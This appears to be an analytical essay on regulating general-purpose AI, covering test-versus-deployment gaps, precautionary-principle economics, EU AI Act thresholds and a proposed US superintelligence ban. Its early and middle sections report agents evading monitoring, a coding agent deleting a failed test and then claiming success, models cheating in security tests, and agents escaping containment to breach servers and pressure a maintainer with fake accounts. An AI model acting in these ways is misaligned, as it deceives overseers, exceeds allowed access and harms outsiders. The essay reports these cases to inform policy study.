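Security tests reward persistence and tricks that would be unwelcome in most jobs, so they may exaggerate how dangerous a model is in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective and telling it a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

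These results suggest that tests overstate the danger, but the suspicion that Anthropic's newer models show in AISI's simulations suggests that tests may understate it. Records of real use avoid some of this difficulty. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of sessions. One agent, for example, deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete, which is bad work but far less serious than attacking a stranger.

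Models can also differ greatly in how often they misbehave. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code about 200 times as often as the later Mythos 5.1, which did so in 0.3% of runs, though the later model's suspicion of being tested may explain part of the gap. The differences were smaller in a separate AISI study of how often models cheated in security tests by going outside the task's limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. CyberScoop reports that the study found no link between cheating and capability, and attributed the behaviour to how developers train their models. This suggests that developers can reduce cheating, and it is a reason to doubt rules that judge a model only by its size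 or training computation.

Some evidence points the other way. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack. A model that refrains only because of practical obstacles may become dangerous when somebody gives it better tools, which is the worry about amplification.

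### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence on biological weapons, a common example of irreversible harm, is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

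The trial's result counts against the claim that chatbots had already turned beginners into competent virologists by 2025. It fits the view that practical skill is a bottleneck, because models of that time did very well on written biology questions. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial can't show how far the much stronger models of late 2026 would help a novice, or how far either generation would help a trained biologist.

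### Too late, or badly contained?

The Hugging Face breach strongly supports the view that rules on deployment come too late. A regulator that examined models only before release would never have seen the model that did most of the damage, whose agents began sending forbidden messages while it was still in training. UK AISI similarly warned that harm may come from agents in internal research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

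The other two episodes fit this reading less well. Some of Anthropic's partners have access to Mythos 5, and Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it sent the false tip. The unusual part was the conditions the testers had set up.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos regards the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents mainly as failures of containment, in which long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Much of the evidence supports this view. AISI opened the internet connection on purpose, an outside partner of Anthropic's left one open by mistake, and OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. An ordinary review of submitted code stopped Mythos 5's worst attack.

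But OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Better monitoring would probably have limited the damage, but it's less clear that ordinary precautions would have kept the agents in. Anthropic blames its own incidents on both weak operational security and poor alignment, which is when models don't reliably act as people intend. Security rules alone wouldn't fix poor alignment, so developers would have to contain every run of a model that looks for ways out.

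The two readings can also be combined. If a developer has to isolate and monitor a model during training, even a rule that requires only decent security must apply before release. Such a rule would be precautionary, but much milder than requiring permission to train. An official reading OpenAI's plans in April seems unlikely to have predicted the message board, but someone with a duty to investigate and the authority to stop the tests in late May or June could probably have prevented the breach.

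So far the companies have mostly written the new rules themselves, although the European Commission reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic. Knight Capital's accident is a reason to want outside checks as well. If the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, as METR estimates, developers have less time to fix their defences before the next model is released.

### The damage so far

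Narrow systems have done far more damage than the general-purpose agents did in these three episodes. Knight's router lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, Michigan's system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen. The agents killed nobody, and there is no sign that they caused outsiders comparable financial loss. Hugging Face had to clean up its systems, a volunteer or two dealt with fake accounts and suspicious code, and OpenAI delayed some of its own research.

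The comparison is somewhat skewed against narrow systems, which handled money, benefits and weapons, often for years, while the agents were mostly in tests that lasted days. AISI also thinks the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being alert. But near misses are easy to exaggerate. Maintainers routinely reject bad code and would have rejected this whoever wrote it.

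The agents' victims were much harder to predict than those of the narrow systems. It was easy to foresee that a faulty trading program would hurt its owner and other traders, but much harder to foresee that a hacking exercise would involve a stranger's open-source project, or that a routine web task would send a false lead to murder detectives. This supports the claim that a general system can do harm in places its developer never considered. But people contained every one of these failures, so the claim that some future failure would be irreversible is still supported only by argument.

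## Can an uncertain catastrophe justify acting before a system is built?

No general-purpose system has caused an irreversible catastrophe, so a government that wants to prevent one has to act on estimates. Economists usually start with the expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, so removing that risk is normally worth paying up to about $10,000.

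### A break-even test

Most measures would remove only part of a risk. A simple test therefore needs four quantities:

- p: the chance of the harm without the measure
- L: the size of the harm, in money
- r: the share of the risk that the measure removes
- C: the cost of the measure

The measure pays if p × r × L is greater than C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a package of restrictions on AI costs $1.2 trillion, roughly 1% of the world's annual output, and removes a tenth of the risk. If the harm is a market crash that would cost $1 trillion, the restrictions cost more than they save however likely the crash is, because even if it were certain, they would save only $0.1 trillion.

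Now suppose the harm is the death of all 8 billion people alive, and each life is worth $1 million. The loss is $8,000 trillion and a tenth of it is $800 trillion, so the restrictions are worth their cost if p exceeds 1.2 ÷ 800 = 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. US agencies value an American life at around $10 million, which would lower the break-even chance to 0.015%. But they base that figure on what Americans will pay for safety, and most people in the world are much poorer.

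Many AI researchers think the risk is far above 0.15%. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These estimates vary with the wording and are guesses about an event with no track record, which is a reason not to take them too literally.

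The value of r matters just as much, and there is even less evidence about it. With the same cost and the same loss, the break-even chance changes like this:

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Chance of catastrophe (p) at which the measure breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 15% |
| 0.01% | none, because the measure never pays |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% should therefore support the restrictions if they remove 1% of that risk and oppose them if they remove 0.1%. The restrictions could even increase the risk, for example if limits in one country moved the work to less careful developers in another.

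For measures that apply before training, r should include only the risk reduction that later measures would miss. Suppose that testing and monitoring a finished model would remove 8% of the risk, and that adding approval before training would raise this to 10%. Then r for the approval is 2%. If the approval costs an extra $1.2 trillion, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.75%, rather than the 0.15% found by using the full 10%.

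### Delay has victims too

If general-purpose AI speeds up medical research, the cost C of delaying it includes preventable deaths as well as compliance work and unused hardware. About 60 million people die every year. If treatments that would prevent 1% of those deaths arrive a year later because of restrictions, 600,000 more people die. Valuing each life at $1 million adds $0.6 trillion to C and raises the break-even chance from 0.15% to about 0.23%. If the treatments would prevent 10% of deaths, the break-even chance rises to 0.9%.

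Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs economic growth against extinction more systematically. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 to them and they consume around $40,000 a year. At first, the risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption a year, which is less than the 10% growth. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra money. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the growth.

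How soon people should stop using AI depends on how fast extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they shouldn't use AI at all for either value of γ. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", but they show that a small change in the risk can reverse the answer.

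Another version of the model treats AI as a single gamble and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Wealth has limited value in this model when γ is above 1. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%. Longer lives matter much more because they directly offset the possible deaths. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people might reasonably accept a large risk for that.

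This is a serious argument against giving up AI, but a weaker one against slowing it down. The gamble is between using AI now and never using it, but a developer that must pass a safety test can still train its model afterwards. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while people can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, lets society choose a pause, and the results from its corrected code show that pausing is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

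In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that companies build it anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the share of it that spending could remove, and other unknowns. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year until the danger had passed, even when future generations were not counted. That is more than the United States spends on defence. But in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

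### Can precaution forbid itself?

If both AI and limits on AI could lead to deaths, a rule against taking risks may rule out every choice. This is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He thinks strong precaution "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and everything in between create some risk. For example, a regulator that must avoid all risk can't approve a model that reads medical scans, since the model may miss a tumour, but can't reject it either, since doctors miss tumours that the model might have caught.

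Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and often react to how bad an outcome is without considering how likely it is. This may well apply to AI, since most people have seen a film about a rogue machine but cannot picture a drug that was never invented because AI was delayed. The same habits can also make people too relaxed. People have no memories of a catastrophe that has never happened, and few governments prepared well for a pandemic before 2020.

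The objection is effective against the strict Wingspread Statement but has little force against the weaker Rio wording. It also does not show that the risks on the two sides are equal.

Any version of the precautionary principle has to specify how bad a harm must be, and how much evidence of it there must be, before precaution is required. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel adds a requirement of consistency, under which a version that requires a precaution must not also forbid it by the same standards of harm and evidence. If several precautions meet this requirement, he prefers the cheaper ones.

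Suppose the rule restricts any activity that could cause a global catastrophe in some scientifically plausible way. A worldwide ban on training, enforced by threats to bomb data centres, would probably fail Steel's test because the threats could plausibly start a nuclear war. A requirement to isolate and monitor models during training would probably pass. It might delay some medicines, but that isn't a global catastrophe, so the delay counts as a drawback of the requirement and not as a reason to forbid it.

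Much then depends on what counts as plausible. Some opponents of restrictions say that if one country slows down, a hostile rival will build superintelligence first, with disastrous results. If that scenario is as well supported as losing control of AI, the restriction fails Steel's requirement. The requirement can't settle which scenario is better supported, but under it neither side can demand proof of the other's catastrophe while assuming its own.

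### When nobody knows the odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein applies this distinction to AI and other hazards in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. He repeats the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could probably give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI may be partly like that.

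A break-even test can still work if the range of outcomes is narrow enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they don't know the odds. For advanced AI, however, both the best and the worst outcomes are enormous, so the range doesn't show whether a rule is worth adopting. Treating all outcomes as equally likely doesn't help much either, because the probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are listed. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is a half, but splitting "no catastrophe" into "modest benefits" and "huge benefits" lowers it to a third.

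Another approach, known as maximin, is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited use of it in 2006. In his example, one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner borrowed his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls:

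- people have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about what they could gain by taking the chance
- the worst outcome is one they could hardly accept

He also requires the threat to be realistic, so that a purely imaginary disaster doesn't count.

An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin strategy. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and there are no reliable estimates of its probability. But people care about possible gains such as cures for diseases, so Gardiner's conditions don't support giving up advanced AI altogether. They better support measures that require society to give up very little, such as making a developer spend an extra week checking that its test environment is secure.

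Sunstein raises the objection that this makes the argument trivial, since of course people should remove a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. He is right in theory, but organisations often skip easy precautions, as OpenAI did when it left its monitoring software out of the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so a rule that requires only obvious precautions can still be useful.

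In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, he accepts a large margin of safety and wants regulators to choose the least costly way of achieving it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that opponents of AI regulation often cite Sunstein's criticism of precaution but overlook this exception. They are right that the principle permits regulating AI, but it doesn't specify how much regulators should give up for safety. In a later article, Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

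### Ruin as a separate category

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues go further in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits local, recoverable harms but not ruin, meaning irreversible harm to a whole system, such as human extinction. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses everything has to stop, even if his later bets would have won.

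Small chances of ruin also add up if people keep taking them. If each year has an independent chance p of ruin, the chance of at least one ruin in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of catastrophe is 0.15% each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14% over a century and 53% over five centuries. A risk that seems acceptable for one year may therefore be unacceptable if it is repeated every year.

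On this view, most failures of narrow systems suit cost-benefit analysis. Knight Capital's faulty router nearly ruined the company, but other brokers took over its business. The deaths of the airmen Patriot shot down were irreversible but did not endanger humanity. General-purpose AI fits the category of ruin better if copies of a model can fail together across many countries, or if people can't regain control of it.

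This argument has two problems. It assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but developers may learn to make AI safer. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. Also, almost anything has some tiny chance of contributing to ruin, so regulators still need to decide which threats are credible. Taleb and colleagues classed genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin, an example Sunstein now considers badly out of date. Decades without disaster suggest that experts in probability can misjudge which technologies pose such a risk, although this record doesn't prove that the crops will always be safe.

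### Tiny chances of vast losses

If a loss is large enough, the break-even test can justify almost any precaution. Suppose extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a number the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used for what Earth could support. At $1 million each, the loss is 10²² dollars. The $1.2 trillion package from the earlier example then breaks even if the chance of extinction is about one in a billion. Hardly anyone could rule out a danger that unlikely, so people could use the test to demand the money for almost any extinction scenario they imagined.

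Bostrom made fun of this kind of reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun promises Pascal an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. Most people think the reasoning goes wrong somewhere, though philosophers disagree about where.

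One reply is to ignore chances below some cut-off, such as one in a million. People usually behave this way, but any cut-off is arbitrary and can mislead. Someone who ignores a thousand separate dangers because each has only a one-in-two-million chance is ignoring a combined chance of about one in 2,000. Another reply is that far-fetched scenarios often cancel out. If it is barely possible that training a model dooms humanity, it is also barely possible that not training it does, and with no evidence either way there is no reason to forgo training.

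Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid the problem by leaving future generations out. They accept that an argument based on vast numbers of future people "overshoots", because it would tell governments to impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy. They then show that some measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test anyway:

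1. A package of US spending on nuclear, biological and AI safety would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
3. Each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years.

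The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement that nobody can check. The AI part of the package is also mostly research, costing up to $10 billion, and wouldn't delay anyone's medicine. The calculation is therefore a good argument for spending more on safety, but not for stopping companies from training models.

The case for precaution needn't involve tiny probabilities. At break-even, the restrictions in the $8,000 trillion example reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points (a tenth of 0.15%). An average American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is similar, at about 0.012%, and people generally don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt to reduce that risk.

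The objection is stronger against particular measures. A person may sensibly think that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still have no idea whether a given licensing rule would change that chance by a hundredth or a millionth of its value. Supporters of the rule therefore have to explain how it would prevent the catastrophe, as well as citing the 5%.

### Does international law require governments to act?

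The arguments so far concern what governments should do. Druzin and colleagues think that international law already obliges them to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many experts warn that AI could cause human extinction, and scientists disagree about how likely this is. That matches the kind of threat that the Rio Declaration describes.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
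3. It can require states to act, and doesn't merely allow them to.
4. Under human rights law, states must protect life, including from private companies and from uncertain threats.
5. States must therefore assess the danger from AI and regulate its development.

The precautionary principle appears in many environmental treaties, but lawyers disagree about whether it binds states. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described "a trend towards" making it part of customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. In 2024 the tribunal said that states must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law, and some scholars think it still applies only to the environment. These sources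 give little support for a duty to regulate software. Druzin and colleagues suggest that developers should have to prove their products safe, though they concede that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support.

It is easier to show that international law permits precaution. In a 1998 case about hormones in beef, the WTO's Appellate Body said that governments may act in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists, which would help a country whose AI rules faced a trade complaint. But the European Union still lost that case because it hadn't based its import ban on a proper risk assessment.

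The right to life is a more promising source of duties, because nearly every state accepts it and human rights courts can hear complaints. The main obstacle is that the threat is so uncertain. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. The risk of extinction from future AI would be very hard to fit into that test.

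Druzin and colleagues reply that the law has since moved beyond immediate threats to particular people. The European court has found that states must protect people from dangerous activities, in cases about a rubbish tip and a reservoir near homes. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, even if nobody dies.

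This shows that a threat needn't be immediate. However, everybody understood how rubbish can explode and reservoirs can flood, whereas experts still dispute whether and how AI could cause extinction. The committee's explicit support for precaution also concerned environmental damage and climate change. Druzin and colleagues cite its 2022 decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, which considered harm from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no violation of the right to life in that case, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could similarly argue that it still has time to protect people from AI.

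The right to life also protects people whom AI might save. The committee lists life-threatening diseases among the dangers that states should address, so a patient could object to a rule that delays a cure. Sunstein's problem of risks on both sides therefore applies here too. The courts usually let states choose how to protect life, and Druzin and colleagues don't say what form AI regulation should take. Even if a court accepted their whole argument, a government might be able to comply by supervising developers and investigating accidents, without requiring permission before a model is trained.

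## Can a law tell narrow systems from general ones?

A government that wants to supervise AI training or require permission for it first has to define which models the rule covers. Most are easy to classify, such as a credit-scoring formula (narrow) or ChatGPT (general). It is harder to classify a huge model that only transcribes speech, or a small chemistry program that could help someone find a poison.

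Lawmakers have tried to distinguish general systems from narrow ones by how much computation was used to train a model and how wide a range of tasks it can do, by a list of dangerous abilities, and by the size of the company that builds the model.

### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates most narrow systems by their use, with special rules for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. It places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. A model counts as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

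The definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. Read literally, this exception could cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI never intended to release it.

The wording is also vague. For example, translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rough numerical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if:

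- its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications
- it can generate language, or turn text into images or video

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A one-billion-parameter model therefore reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's experts looked at eight reference models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

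These are small models by current standards. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft set the threshold even lower, at 10²². The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be.

The numerical test is only a guide. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* says that a large model that can only transcribe speech or sharpen images isn't general-purpose, even if it meets the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model below 10²³ FLOP may still be general-purpose if it handles a wide enough range of tasks. These exceptions are sensible, but a developer with an unusual model still has to guess what a court would consider a wide range of tasks, even though the number was supposed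 to settle whether a model is general.

Classifying systems by their type of output can also give odd results. AlphaFold 3, which Bengio and colleagues count as general-purpose, would probably fail the European test because it produces molecular structures instead of language or pictures.

### Why training computation is a weakening proxy

The AI Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also apply the duties to a model below this threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users.

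Computation is useful as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support such rules.

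Hooker's objection has become stronger since then, for three reasons.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take an eighth as much two years later, so a new model could be just as capable but fall well below the line.

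A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the change is large enough. The guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the computation used to train the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company can't find out how much computation the original used, and the original has systemic risk, it can use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The DeepSeek fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that buys about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 0.2% of the threshold. A company could therefore improve a model considerably and stay far below the threshold.

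**Computation during use.** Longer reasoning and better tools also make a model more capable, and neither changes the amount of computation used in training.

For these reasons, a fixed threshold misses more and more capable models. It also covers more ordinary ones as computing power gets cheaper. A cluster that delivers 10²⁰ useful operations a second, like the one in the earlier calculation about copies, performs 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. Lawmakers can raise the threshold to exclude ordinary models, but it would then miss even more small, capable ones.

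### A list of dangerous abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, or S. 5493, relies mainly on what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced it on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*:

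- a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks
- a system that could work out how to destroy humanity, or take away its power, and then do it

The bill goes well beyond superintelligence, however. An article by Del Schlangen in Reason explains that it also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. Schlangen's article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these:

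- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

One trait is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside the company that built it.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The bill thus uses a computation threshold as well as a list of abilities. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

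People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Courts could also order a company to dissolve (Ganglani, 2026, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, so a developer could be guilty without intending to build a banned system.

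The bill is unlikely to pass the current Congress, which Republicans control, but some employees of leading AI companies support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

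When Sanders and Casar first announced the bill on 3 September, they used a broader definition. In their release summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. This describes AGI at least as well as superintelligence.

OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the earlier wording, the permanent ban might have covered a product already on sale.

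The introduced version requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, so this part of the ban would not cover a system that only matches people. But any definition of this kind depends on which humans the system has to beat. A model that is slightly better than the average person at most tasks is far weaker than one that outperforms the world's best experts.

The earlier summary also covered systems that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This was a reasonable attempt to deal with amplification, but a developer would have to predict what other people could do with its model, and how easily.

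The ban on systems that could destroy or disempower humanity doesn't explicitly require a system to be general, so Ganglani suggests that it could cover a narrow model that designs pathogens. This seems doubtful, because the system must be able to both plan the destruction of humanity and carry it out. A program that can only propose DNA sequences can't do either. The trait concerning weapons design fits such a program much better.

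### Does the bill ban today's models?

Schlangen objects that models already in use have the listed traits. His best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when introducing it that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the ban on precursor traits would immediately cover leading models, however far those models are from superintelligence.

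Events of the past year mostly support him. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and METR estimates that AI has helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic. The evidence for the weapons trait is less clear, since the laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

The sponsors might reply that if models already have dangerous abilities, that is a reason to act now. Sanders argues that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar says no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. He also expects AI to contribute to medical breakthroughs, and says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems.

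This is a fair answer to the complaint that the bill acts too early. But the bill's title suggests a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, while its precursor clause could make it illegal to possess some of the most widely used software in the world. Voters and members of Congress might reasonably support one ban and oppose the other.

The traits also have no clear minimum. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, deceived humans by bluffing, although it could only play poker. Ganglani notes that automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many training settings and keeps the best, is a weak form of AI improving AI. A court could exclude both on the ground that neither could lead to superintelligence, but people who face 20 years in prison will want a more certain rule.

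A developer often can't know whether a model can hack into computers until it has trained and tested the model. If the model can, the developer already possesses a banned system. Under the earlier summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so the sponsors evidently expect companies to find some. A good law would need to protect developers who promptly report such a discovery, since otherwise they would have a reason not to look.

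In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. This would avoid the problem with deception, but the bill would need to define recursive self-improvement. S. 5493 uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

Other drafts treat precursors more mildly. The *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence in Britain but only "monitor and restrict" its precursors. According to Congress Docket, an earlier US Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. This would make an outdated threshold easier to correct.

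### Regulating the developer

Governments can also apply rules to the company that builds a model. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) justifies the focus on such models on the usual grounds that they are "highly generalizable" and could help someone cure a disease or design the next pandemic. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

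California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a purer version in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They would choose which companies to regulate by features such as total spending on AI research and development. Their main reason is that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank as a whole, not just its individual loans.

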